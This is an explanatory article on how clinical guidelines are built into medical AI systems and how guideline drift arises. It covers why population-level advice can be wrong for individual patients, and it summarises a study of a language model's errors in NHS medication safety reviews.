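# Medical AI between changing clinical guidelines and the individual patient

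## What are clinical guidelines, and how do they get into medical AI?

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for managing a condition, published by a professional society or public body for clinicians and patients. It might cover who should take a cholesterol-lowering drug, at what age a child should have a vaccine, or which medicines to try in heart failure and in what order. By 2011, when the Institute of Medicine published *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, an international database listed more than 3,700 guidelines from 39 countries.

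Software that advises on patient care has drawn on clinical guidelines for decades, and the language models that doctors and the public now consult draw on them too. Panels write guidelines for populations, so the software's advice may not suit an individual patient. The advice may also be out of date if the software isn't updated when panels revise their guidelines.

### How a panel reaches a recommendation

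The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, wanted guideline panels to include clinicians from several disciplines, experts in research methods, and patients or their representatives. Members with a financial or professional stake in the result should be a minority, the chair should have no such stake, and funders should take no part in the work.

The panel asks precise questions, such as whether a treatment changes a particular outcome in a particular group of patients, compared with a specific alternative. Reviewers then carry out a systematic review, in which they search for all the relevant studies and appraise them by a method fixed in advance. Randomised trials carry the most weight where they exist. The Institute of Medicine found that there is usually no relevant evidence for patients with several illnesses.

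After the evidence is reviewed, a guideline committee must judge what to recommend, without a formula to decide for it. Committees that write guidelines for England's health service work from a manual by NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. One chapter, *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, states that "evidence alone cannot determine the content of a recommendation". The committee weighs the size and importance of the benefits against the harms, discusses whether effects seen in studies would hold in ordinary practice, and considers cost. If the evidence is too thin, it may use its own experience to make a recommendation by consensus, call for research, or, sparingly, make no recommendation. Readers therefore can't tell from a one-line recommendation alone whether it rests on large trials or on the committee's experience.

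Outside reviewers and the public then comment on a draft. The finished guideline should include the date of its evidence review and a date for the next one, and the panel should revise it sooner if, say, a study finds a serious harm. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that medical AI relies too heavily on guidelines, which they say take years to write and are sometimes hundreds of pages long.

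### Strong and conditional recommendations

Many panels grade their recommendations with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) defines the strength of a recommendation as the panel's confidence that the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones across the range of patients the recommendation is meant for. Under the newest version of the rules, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the balance is clear and a conditional one, which older texts call weak, when it is less clear.

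Panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, and the two ratings are easy to confuse. Low-certainty evidence nearly always leads to a conditional recommendation, but high-certainty evidence can still lead to one. For example, excellent trials might show that a drug prevents a few strokes and causes almost as many serious bleeds. The choice would still depend on how a particular patient weighs strokes against bleeds.

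The wording of a recommendation usually indicates its grade. NICE committees write "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weak one. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on chronic failure of transplanted lungs uses "we recommend" and "we suggest", and defines both in a table. "We recommend" expresses the belief that all or almost all informed people would follow the advice, while "we suggest" expresses the belief that most would but a substantial number would not.

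According to *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines*, a strong recommendation spares the clinician from going through the evidence with every patient. The clinician still has to check that the patient belongs to the group the panel meant it for, and to accept a refusal. Health services can also treat adherence to strong recommendations as a measure of quality and expect a written reason for any departure, as the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* mentions. With a conditional recommendation, the clinician usually has to go back to the underlying evidence and decide with the patient. That shared decision is part of the recommendation, so software that turns "consider" into "prescribe" changes the advice.

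Even strong recommendations are not binding. Thomas's *From populations to people* reproduces NICE's standard notice to professionals, which states that applying the recommendations is not mandatory and does not override their responsibility to decide what suits the individual. NICE also tells patients that there may be a good medical reason if their care departs from a recommendation.

### The kinds of clinical AI

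Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1970s. Its simplest form is a hand-written rule, such as "IF the patient takes drug A and a doctor orders drug B, THEN show a warning." *Vaccination Schedules Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Jing, Min and colleagues, 2025) notes that most systems in use still rely on hand-written rules.

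A risk score is a published formula that turns a few facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, into the probability of an event within some period. The doctor or the software compares the result with a threshold for treatment. Trained prediction models also produce probabilities, but a learning algorithm works out how the variables relate to the outcome from large numbers of past records. These models often use many more variables, and users may be unable to see why a given patient scored high. A hospital might run one in the background to warn of sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection.

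Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and draft recommendations in ordinary language. Some answer only from what they learned in training, while others use retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, works this way.

### How guidelines enter the software

**Coded rules.** The most direct way to put a guideline into medical AI is for people to rewrite it as rules. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes its childhood vaccination schedule as a few tables with notes, for readers who know medicine. Jing and colleagues turned the 2022 edition into explicit rules by hand. One of them spelled out every implied condition, and two others checked the result. They ended up with 465 rules for 19 vaccines, whereas a 1997 conversion had 263 rules.

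When the schedule changes, somebody has to find each affected rule, rewrite it and retest it on invented patients, both those who should trigger it and those who should not. Organisations seldom share their rules, so each one repeats this work, and Jing and colleagues warn that smaller practices without the staff to do it may keep using outdated rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in clinical recommendations among the causes of malfunctioning alerts. One remedy is to write guidelines that are easier to program. A 2025 checklist, *Development of computable guidelines*, recommends that panels use unambiguous language and clearly defined data elements. This is easier for a vaccine interval than for a recommendation that depends on the patient's preferences.

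**Thresholds on a risk score.** Here the guideline supplies both the risk equation and the cut-off for treatment, and the two have to change together. American guidance on statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, long used the "pooled cohort equations" to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, with 7.5% as the main threshold for treatment. The 2026 guideline replaced them with newer equations called PREVENT and lowered the thresholds. According to Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the panel recommends drug treatment from a risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient.

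Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, had already estimated what would happen if the risk equations were updated but the treatment threshold was not. They ran the old and new equations on the records of 50,123 primary care patients at one US medical centre. The average estimated risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with the new ones. Among the 36,430 patients who were not on a statin, using the new equations with the old 7.5% threshold cut the number eligible by 78.2%, from 9,541 to 2,079. With a 3% threshold, the number rose by 27.5%. So a clinic that installs the new calculator but leaves the old threshold in its reminder software would, without any panel having recommended it, stop advising statins for most of the people it used to advise.

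The overall figure also hides differences between groups. At the 3% threshold, eligibility rose by 32.7% among White patients and fell by 4.7% among Black patients. Under the 2026 guideline, calculating the risk is only the first step, so a calculator that reports only a percentage leaves out the rest of the recommendation. Clinicians should then adjust the risk for factors the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease, and order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries if doubt remains.

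**Outcome labels in training data.** A prediction model learns from past patients, each labeled by whether the outcome occurred, and consensus documents often define that outcome. Sepsis is the standard example. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) use it to illustrate what they call a definition-level shift. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, which changed which patients count as cases. Models trained on the old labels risk becoming "time-locked" to an outdated standard.

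The definition of sepsis is changing again. Sepsis-3 requires a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a scale of how badly six organ systems are failing. In October 2025, a revised scale, SOFA-2, changed the scoring for all six. According to *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, the changes may substantially alter which patients clinicians identify as having sepsis. To follow such a revision, a developer has to relabel the old records, then retrain and retest the model. Relabelling works only if the records contain the right measurements, such as urine output relative to body weight, which SOFA-2 uses to score the kidneys.

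How researchers derive the labels may matter too. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium drifted away from patients' actual outcomes. The researchers suspected that the labels were the cause, but did not test this. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which depend on changeable coding habits, while the kidney-injury labels came from an algorithm based on laboratory values. A model can also become less accurate while its label stays the same, if a new treatment protocol changes the outcomes of patients who look the same on admission as earlier patients did.

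**Training text.** Language models learn guidelines from the text they are trained on. Kaul and Khurshid tabulated the training data of recent medical AI models and found guidelines in most of the language models, sometimes because developers chose them and sometimes because they were collected in a sweep of the web. What a model learned is spread across billions of weights and mixed with superseded editions and the articles that quote them, so a developer can't update a guideline by editing a line of code. Adding a new edition to the training data doesn't remove what the model learned from the old ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may have to unlearn recommendations that panels have reversed, because the old advice can be ineffective or dangerous. To keep up with changes, a developer can train the model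 further, replace it, or supply the current text with each question.

**Retrieved documents** seem the easiest of these to update, since an editor can replace one quickly. Part of AMIE, a research system from Google, searches only clinical guidelines when it draws up a treatment plan, and cites them. When a guideline changes, someone must add the new edition and withdraw or mark the old one, or the search may return either. The model also keeps its earlier training, which can conflict with the retrieved text. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models facing such a conflict sometimes kept to the outdated version and sometimes deferred to a flawed document.

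Guidelines also determine what counts as a good answer when medical AI is tested. HealthBench Professional marks an AI's replies to medical professionals in 525 conversations, using 1,135 criteria set by clinicians. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that about 86% of the criteria concerning clinical facts or decisions come directly from a passage in a guideline or a similar authoritative document. Large studies of actual practice put doctors' agreement with guidelines at only about 55% to 60%, which suggests that clinicians who write marking criteria follow guidelines more closely than those who treat patients. Doctors depart from guidelines partly through ignorance or old habit and partly through good judgement, and these figures don't show how much is due to each.

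When a guideline is revised, someone must rewrite the affected marking criteria, or a model that gives the new advice will lose marks for it. Doing this by hand is slow, so Bergamaschi and colleagues automated it for BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that condenses guidelines and other evidence for clinicians. Their software turns each entry into a decision tree, and each path through the tree into an invented patient with marking criteria. It can also compare two editions of an entry and write cases about the differences. This comparison produced 630 cases on 140 recently updated topics.

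Guidelines often enter a single product by several of these routes. A language model with retrieval, for example, has guidelines in its training text, in the documents it searches, and in the tests its makers use to evaluate it. Updating the documents does not change the training text or the tests.

### Two different conflicts

What guidance recommends can differ from what a patient needs in two ways, and Kaul and Khurshid give a published case of each. In one, an 87-year-old woman with heart disease was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the ankles swell, and furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling. The furosemide had worsened her low potassium, for which she took potassium tablets, and she was missing doses. Her doctor recognised a prescribing cascade, in which a drug's side effect is mistaken for a new illness and treated with another drug. The doctor replaced the diltiazem,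 reduced the furosemide and simplified the rest of her medication. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, the "guideline-directed" answer was to increase the furosemide and add two more drugs.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and the doctor's plan counts as correct here because the patient did well on it. But guidelines do not usually deal with cascades, so a newer edition would probably not have helped. Current guidance can still be wrong for a patient. This may be true even for someone with no cascade, since panels work largely from average effects, and a treatment that helps on average may not help everyone.

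The other case came from the Mayo Clinic. OpenEvidence based its reasoning on guidelines from 2018, which centred on a widely available proxy measure. It passed over more precise laboratory results in the patient's record and did not mention that newer guidelines might treat them differently. This is guideline drift, the growing gap between the guidance built into an AI system and the guidance now in force. It can affect every patient to whom the changed recommendation applies, and a developer or hospital can fix it for all of them at once by changing the rule, threshold, label or document. There is no such fix for the woman with the swollen ankles, whose doctor needed to know the order in which she had started her medicines. In daily use the two conflicts are hard to tell apart, because either can lead a doctor to dismiss an alert and a count of dismissed alerts does not distinguish between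 them.

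## When is advice that is right on average wrong for one patient?

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to receive a treatment or not, then compares the outcomes of the two groups. The mean difference is the average treatment effect, and guideline panels rely heavily on such averages. A positive average means that the group as a whole did better with the treatment, but some patients may have gained nothing or done worse.

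### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter and causes a serious harm, such as a major bleed, in 2 of every 100 people who take it. The quarter is a relative risk reduction, a proportion of the patient's starting risk. The absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the drug lowers that risk, so it depends on the starting risk.

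| | Patient at 20% risk | Patient at 4% risk | Even mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Risk with the drug | 15% | 3% | 9% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Serious harm from the drug | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Net effect | +3 | −1 | +1 |

In a trial with equal numbers of each kind of patient, the average net gain would be 1 point, so a rule for the whole group would be to treat everyone. Yet for half of them, the drug is twice as likely to cause a serious harm as to prevent a heart attack. Benefit and harm are equal at a heart attack risk of 8%, because a quarter of that risk equals the 2 points of harm.

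The drug produces the same relative reduction in both patients, but the absolute reduction is five times as large in one as in the other. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, define variation in treatment effect as a non-random difference in the size or direction of an effect between patients with different characteristics. They add that whether such variation is present depends on the scale, and they consider the absolute scale more relevant to decisions about care.

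A decade earlier, *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) gave a similar example in which high-risk patients were a minority. The imaginary treatment also cuts risk by a quarter, and it seriously harms 2 in 1,000 patients a year, or 1 in 100 over five years. Three-quarters of the patients have a five-year risk of 4%, and the rest have a risk of 20%. The overall net gain is 1 percentage point, all of which goes to the high-risk quarter. If the two risks are 2% and 30% instead, the overall gain rises to 1.25 points, but the low-risk three-quarters are worse off with the treatment.

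Such a wide spread of risk is common. According to the same paper, the outcome rate in the highest-risk quarter of a large trial is often 5 to 20 times the rate in the lowest. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a trial of coordinated care for people with an irregular heart rhythm. The relative effect on deaths was the same at every level of risk, but the absolute fall in the death rate was 12.0 percentage points in the highest-risk quarter and 3.3 in the lowest. The margin of error for the lowest-risk quarter included no reduction.

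### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the example, higher risk always means a larger gain from treatment, but this isn't true for patients who are likely to die of something else first or whose disease is too advanced to treat. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, describe a trial of implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms, in people with heart failure. The devices reduced deaths overall, but mostly among patients in the third and fourth fifths of risk. Selby and colleagues suspect that irreversible disease or other causes of death make treatment futile in the patients at highest risk.

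The example also leaves out time. A preventive drug's time to benefit is how long people must take it before it helps a measurable share of them. *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in adults* cites an analysis of statins by Yourman and colleagues, which covered eight trials with 65,383 adults aged 50 to 75 who had no known cardiovascular disease. It took 2.5 years of treatment to prevent one major cardiovascular event per 100 people. A healthy 75-year-old woman can expect to live about 12 more years, long enough to benefit. A frail person of the same age with several illnesses can expect fewer than five, and someone near the end of life may die before the drug would have helped.

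A drug's harms can begin at a different time from its benefits, so doctors also speak of a "time to harm", as *Implementation of risk-based lipid-lowering therapies in older (age ≥ 65 years)* notes. A drug that can cause bleeding from the first week but prevents heart attacks only after some years is a poor choice for a person with a year to live, even if their risk of a heart attack is high. Trials of stopping medicines address the separate question of whether people who already take a preventive drug can safely stop.

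The trials did not include many of the patients whose cases raise these doubts. *Systematic review of clinical practice guidelines recommendations about primary cardiovascular disease prevention* reports that trials have generally excluded older people, and that the older people who do take part are fitter than others their age. In one analysis of cancer drug trials, cited in *Multiple diseases and polypharmacy in the elderly*, 9% of the participants were over 75, compared with 31% of all Americans with cancer. For a frail 85-year-old, both the "quarter" and the "2 in 100" may come from younger and healthier people. The benefit could be smaller or larger than the trial showed, and the harm is often less certain than the benefit.

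Finally, the net effect in the table weights a serious bleed and a heart attack equally. A patient who dreads a heart attack twice as much as a bleed should count the benefit double, which lowers the break-even risk from 8% to 4%. Someone who cares most about staying independent, or about taking fewer tablets, might refuse the drug even at 20% risk. Trials often don't measure such outcomes.

### Five guidelines for one woman

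Most guidelines deal with a single disease, and the problems multiply when a patient has several. In Australian and Scottish studies, about 70% of people over 75 had two or more chronic conditions. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) asked what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline at once. They invented a 79-year-old woman with five conditions of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. They combined the recommendations into one plan and made it as simple and cheap as they could, choosing generic drugs, the fewest daily doses and, where possible, drugs that treated two conditions.

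She ended up with 12 medicines.

| Condition | Medicines | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril | Hydrochlorothiazide may raise blood sugar a little and make glyburide less effective |
| Type 2 diabetes | glyburide, metformin, aspirin, lovastatin | Aspirin with naproxen raises the risk of bleeding; aspirin with glyburide may cause low blood sugar; aspirin may make lisinopril less effective |
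| Osteoarthritis | naproxen, omeprazole | Naproxen can raise blood pressure and make the diuretic, hydrochlorothiazide, less effective |
| Osteoporosis | alendronate, calcium with vitamin D | Calcium may lower the level of alendronate in the blood; aspirin with alendronate can upset the stomach |
| COPD | ipratropium, albuterol | None known |

The plan came to 19 doses a day, taken at five times between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., plus a weekly tablet after which she had to sit upright for half an hour. The medicines cost $406 a month at the prices of the time. The plan also included 14 things to do besides taking medicines, and some of the advice conflicted. The osteoporosis panel recommended weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes panel warned that some people with advanced nerve damage in the feet should avoid it.

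The woman is imaginary, and Boyd and colleagues had to use their own judgement where a guideline was vague. Other doctors might have written a slightly different list, though the researchers doubted it would be much simpler. No single recommendation in the plan is obviously a mistake, but each panel considered its own disease, so none had weighed the whole list.

Boyd and colleagues also checked whether guidelines for nine common chronic diseases helped with such patients. Four addressed older people with several conditions. Only the diabetes guideline discussed how long treatment takes to help relative to life expectancy, and none discussed the total burden of treatment or trading long-term benefit against quality of life now. Seven mentioned patients' preferences, often without explaining how to use them. As reported in *CPGs may not be best for older patients*, Boyd advised clinicians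 to find out what matters most to the patient and which risks and burdens they will tolerate, and then decide together.

The researchers worried most about payment. If insurers reward doctors for following each single-disease guideline, a doctor who sensibly leaves out four of the 12 medicines looks like a bad doctor. An AI system graded against the same guidelines would also lose marks for leaving them out.

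These guidelines are more than 20 years old. *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* reports that several guidelines now deal with multiple illness and the many medicines that come with it. Its working group, which Boyd first chaired, still finds it hard to write recommendations that are useful in daily practice without getting lost in thousands of combinations of diseases. Boyd and colleagues had expected that guidelines for particular combinations would be unwieldy and that there would be little evidence to put in them.

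### From averages to individuals

Subgroup analysis is the traditional way to look for differences in a treatment's effect within a trial. It compares the effect in men and women, then in old and young patients, and so on. Each subgroup includes only some of the trial's patients, so a comparison can easily miss a real difference, and making many comparisons will turn up false differences by chance. The results are also hard to apply to individual patients. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to three subgroups, and the results for women, older patients and patients with diabetes may conflict.

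**Risk-based analysis** considers the characteristics together. The PATH statement, which 16 experts drew up, recommends it for most trials that find an overall benefit. Researchers start with a formula that predicts the outcome from several facts about each patient, preferably one already tested elsewhere. If none exists, they build one from the trial's treated and untreated patients together, because a formula fitted to the untreated group alone can create differences that aren't real. They then sort the patients by predicted risk, often into quarters, and compare treated with untreated patients in each risk group. They report the benefit on both scales and the serious harms for each group.

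Kent and colleagues illustrate this with RITA-3, a trial that compared an invasive with a non-invasive approach to acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The highest-risk eighth of patients had about eight times as many bad outcomes as the lowest-risk quarter. The invasive approach did more good than harm for the highest-risk patients but did not benefit the low-risk patients.

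**Models of individual treatment effect**, which the PATH statement calls effect models, need more data. They include the treatment and let its relative effect vary with the patient's characteristics, so they can show that a drug works better in one kind of patient for reasons unrelated to risk. Some are ordinary regressions and others use machine learning. Despite their name, they still estimate the effect for people who share the patient's recorded characteristics.

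Selby and colleagues describe an analysis of steroids for pneumonia. Steroids reduced deaths overall, but a risk-based analysis found that 36% of patients had almost nothing to gain because their risk was low. An effect model instead singled out C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that the risk formula had left out. Nearly half the patients had low levels of it and no predicted benefit, but they still had the side effects. The effect model did better than the risk model when the researchers tried both on other trials.

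Selby and colleagues collected 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH statement and used either approach. They judged that 24 of the reports showed a difference between patients that was believable and large enough to change treatment. In one, the blood thinner apixaban prevented clots in people with cancer, but the two-thirds of patients whose risk of a clot was below 8% had no benefit and more bleeding. Some trials with no overall effect also showed differences. Low-dose aspirin had no average effect in healthy people over 70, but the fifth at highest risk appeared to benefit.

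The rate of 24 in 65 can't be assumed to hold for trials in general, because these reports came from researchers who were looking for an important difference, and those who expected none had less reason to look. Kent also co-wrote both the PATH statement and the review of its uses.

**Single-patient trials**, also called n-of-1 trials, test a treatment on the patient who needs the answer. The patient takes the drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order and without knowing which is which, and records the symptoms. Statins are a good candidate because, as *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* explains, it's hard for a patient or doctor to tell whether a particular ache comes from the drug. Severe muscle damage is rare, at about 1 extra case per 10,000 people treated for a year, but many people believe that statins often cause muscle pain. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* points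 out that the average from a large trial doesn't explain an individual patient's pain, and that quoting it may sound like an accusation of lying.

In StatinWISE, a British series of such trials, researchers planned to recruit 200 people who had stopped taking a statin because of muscle symptoms or were considering stopping. *Study protocol for statin web-based investigation of side effects (StatinWISE)* describes six two-month periods, each on either atorvastatin or placebo. Patients scored their symptoms daily in the last week of each period, and at the end of the trial they saw their own results for the statin and the placebo side by side.

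That takes a year, and it works only for effects that come and go within weeks. A patient can't alternate a statin with placebo to learn whether it will prevent a heart attack, because the heart attack may come once or never. Single-patient trials remain uncommon even where they would work, and *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* attributes this to their complicated design, difficult statistics and doctors' unfamiliarity with them. Doctors routinely run looser tests on one patient, without the placebo or the random order, as when the doctor of the 87-year-old woman with swollen ankles replaced her diltiazem and watched what happened.

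### Do the differences hold up?

The main objection to tailoring treatment is that most claims about which patients benefit have been poorly supported. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims* (Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski, 2017) checked such claims in the abstracts of randomised trials. The trial's own data supported only 46 of 117, according to Maestro Database's summary of the study (2017). Other researchers had tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none of the attempts succeeded.

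Cancer research has the same problem. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 large trials that reported subgroup results. It rated the credibility of 101 claims that a treatment's effect differed between subgroups, and found 94 low or very low and none high. Only one trial had corrected for the number of comparisons. One trial suggested that adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy helped stomach cancer patients whose lymph nodes were affected, but a second trial in only those patients found no difference.

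Statistical significance gives little protection against false differences between groups of patients. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids* describes a trial of surgery on the neck arteries in which the benefit appeared to vary with the patient's month of birth. The probability of such a result by chance alone was less than 1 in 1,000. Nobody believed it because it was absurd, but an equally accidental result for age or blood pressure might have entered a guideline.

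Nobody can observe an individual's treatment effect in an ordinary trial, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, and researchers never see what would have happened otherwise. If a patient takes the drug and has no heart attack, the drug may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. Sorting patients into "responders" and "non-responders" by how they fared is therefore a mistake. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* cites work by Atkinson and Batterham showing that measured changes can differ widely between people even when the true effect is identical for everyone. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* adds that symptoms and apparent response vary within one person over time, and asks whether precision medicine is a dead end outside diseases with a dominant genetic cause.

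These objections apply most strongly to effect models. Selby and colleagues found 10 of 31 claims from such models credible, compared with 20 of 23 from risk-based analyses. Two teams applied the same machine-learning method to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and one found that the effect varied between patients while the other did not. Nine of the 10 credible effect models had passed a test on patients from outside the original data, which is the best available evidence that their findings were not due to chance.

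Risk-based analysis is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on discovering a special group. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion and people's risks differ, their absolute benefits must differ too. Researchers also make one planned comparison instead of dozens. The scoring criteria favour this approach because they give credit for few comparisons and prior evidence, but both are good reasons to trust a result. The assumption of a constant proportion still needs checking, because the relative effect also varied in eight of the credible risk-based reports. In two of those eight, low-risk patients benefited while high-risk patients did not.

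Kent and colleagues concede that individual effects can't be observed in such trials and that a patient has no uniquely identifiable risk. But they reply that "clinicians are required to make decisions one patient at a time". Applying the trial average to everyone is also a prediction about individuals, and it assumes that their differences don't matter. Kent and colleagues argued in 2010 that the failures of subgroup analysis don't justify going back to expert opinion either, though how well judgement compares with formulas is a separate research question.

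Wright and colleagues compared old and new risk equations in the same patients and found that the average risks differed about twofold. An error of that size would not change the advice for the patient in the example with a 20% risk, who would still gain slightly if the true figure were 10%. For a patient at 7% or 9%, the choice of calculator could determine whether the drug appears to help or harm, so that person's feelings about heart attacks and bleeds are a better guide than the exact risk estimate.

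## Do language models adapt guidelines to the patient in front of them?

To adapt a guideline to one patient, a doctor has to notice what makes that patient different, such as frailty or a side effect, and then change the plan. A language model could fail at either step. Exam questions are a poor test of this because they tend to contain little beyond the relevant facts, whereas a real health record may have a thousand entries, most of them irrelevant to the decision.

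### Medication reviews on real records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The model received each patient's coded history in date order, including diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, but not the notes that doctors write in their own words. It had to list any safety problems with the patient's medicines and propose what to do about them, without being able to look up guidelines or drug information.

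The researchers deliberately chose many difficult patients. A third of the original 300 matched a hand-written safety rule, such as one for people who take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, without folic acid. Another third matched no rule but had similar ages and numbers of prescriptions. The rest came from the general population of patients who matched no rule, half of whom the model had flagged. The researchers dropped 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, leaving 277. An experienced clinician marked each problem on the model's list as right or wrong, added any that were missing, and judged the proposed action.

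The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206 (a sensitivity of 100%) and correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71 (a specificity of 83.1%). It was much worse at identifying the specific problems and choosing what to do about them. It got every problem right for only 121 of the 206, and it also proposed the right action for only 71 of those 121. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 it correctly did not flag.

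Normand and colleagues then sorted 178 failures by cause. They classed 25 as factual errors and 153 as contextual, meaning that the model misjudged the patient's situation, the limits of the record or the way the health service works.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Advising a patient to pause methotrexate without asking the specialist who prescribed it |
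| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 | Advising a frail 80-year-old to restart four heart drugs |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of a blood pressure tablet as a duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
| Factual errors | 25 | Identifying a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate as an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Advising a patient to stop amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

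An 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, chronic kidney disease and documented frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker, all standard drugs for her heart condition. A language model listed these as omissions and recommended restarting all four. The clinician judged that stopping them had been appropriate end-of-life planning, although restarting them might have been right for someone younger and fitter.

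The researchers had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. In the prompt, they instructed the model to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, and they listed preventive medicines "in patients with very high frailty or limited life expectancy" among the matters that need no action. These instructions were not enough to make the model allow for frailty reliably.

However, the record didn't explain why the woman had stopped the drugs or what she wanted, so the clinician had to infer the reason from the same coded entries. The inference is plausible, since she stopped four heart drugs while frail and seriously ill, but a doctor in the surgery would have asked her. Asking would also have been a good answer from the model, but the prompt discouraged it. The researchers had demanded specific actions, such as "Stop diltiazem" instead of "Review cardiac medications", to avoid bland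 advice to "see a doctor". They acknowledge that this may have contributed to the model's overconfidence.

Other failures in the same group can't be attributed to a missing explanation. One patient had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), heart failure and low blood pressure, and was taking several drugs that lower blood pressure. The model correctly concluded that the patient needed fewer of them, but it chose to stop nebivolol, which was also controlling the heart rate. Stopping amlodipine would have been safer. The model also missed medicines that patients probably no longer needed, which developers have built dedicated programs to find. One was a high-dose statin taken by an 84-year-old man with dementia who was receiving palliative care. The model advised a lower dose because of his liver tests, whereas the clinician would have stopped the statin if the patient agreed.

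Simple rules have a similar weakness. Of the 73 patients who met one of the hand-written safety rules, 22 had a problem that the clinician did not think needed action. But the clinician found something else wrong in 20 of those 22, so the rules were still good at finding patients who needed a review.

### How serious were the mistakes?

A clinician also rated the harm that would probably result if somebody followed each faulty recommendation without checking it. The clinician rated 48.3% of the failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as causing mild harm and 7.5% as causing moderate harm. In one failure, which could have caused severe harm, the model advised a 76-year-old woman to stop verapamil immediately, although she was probably taking it to control her heart rate. No failure seemed likely to cause a death. Normand and colleagues caution that there may be fewer chances for disaster in reviews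 of long-term medicines than in emergency care.

The model performed worse on more complex patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients on four medicines or fewer and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. Single-disease guidelines fit these patients worst, so the decline is consistent with the model following such guidelines too closely. But age, medicines and conditions together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, and the model also made many errors in simpler patients.

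The study's main weakness is that a single clinician did the marking and saw the model's output first, which makes agreement more likely. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers used the fact that the model's answers often changed when they ran it ten times on each patient. From this, they calculated that its yes-or-no answers should have been right about 87.8% of the time at most, yet the clinician agreed with 95.7% of them. The perfect sensitivity is therefore the least trustworthy figure in the study, and the clinician may have missed some other mistakes.

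The study also made the task harder than necessary by providing no doctors' notes, no drug database and no way to ask questions. A system with these would probably have avoided some of the failures. For instance, a drug database would have corrected the error about isosorbide mononitrate. Looking up guidelines would have helped less with the 80-year-old, because the relevant guidelines recommend the drugs she had stopped.

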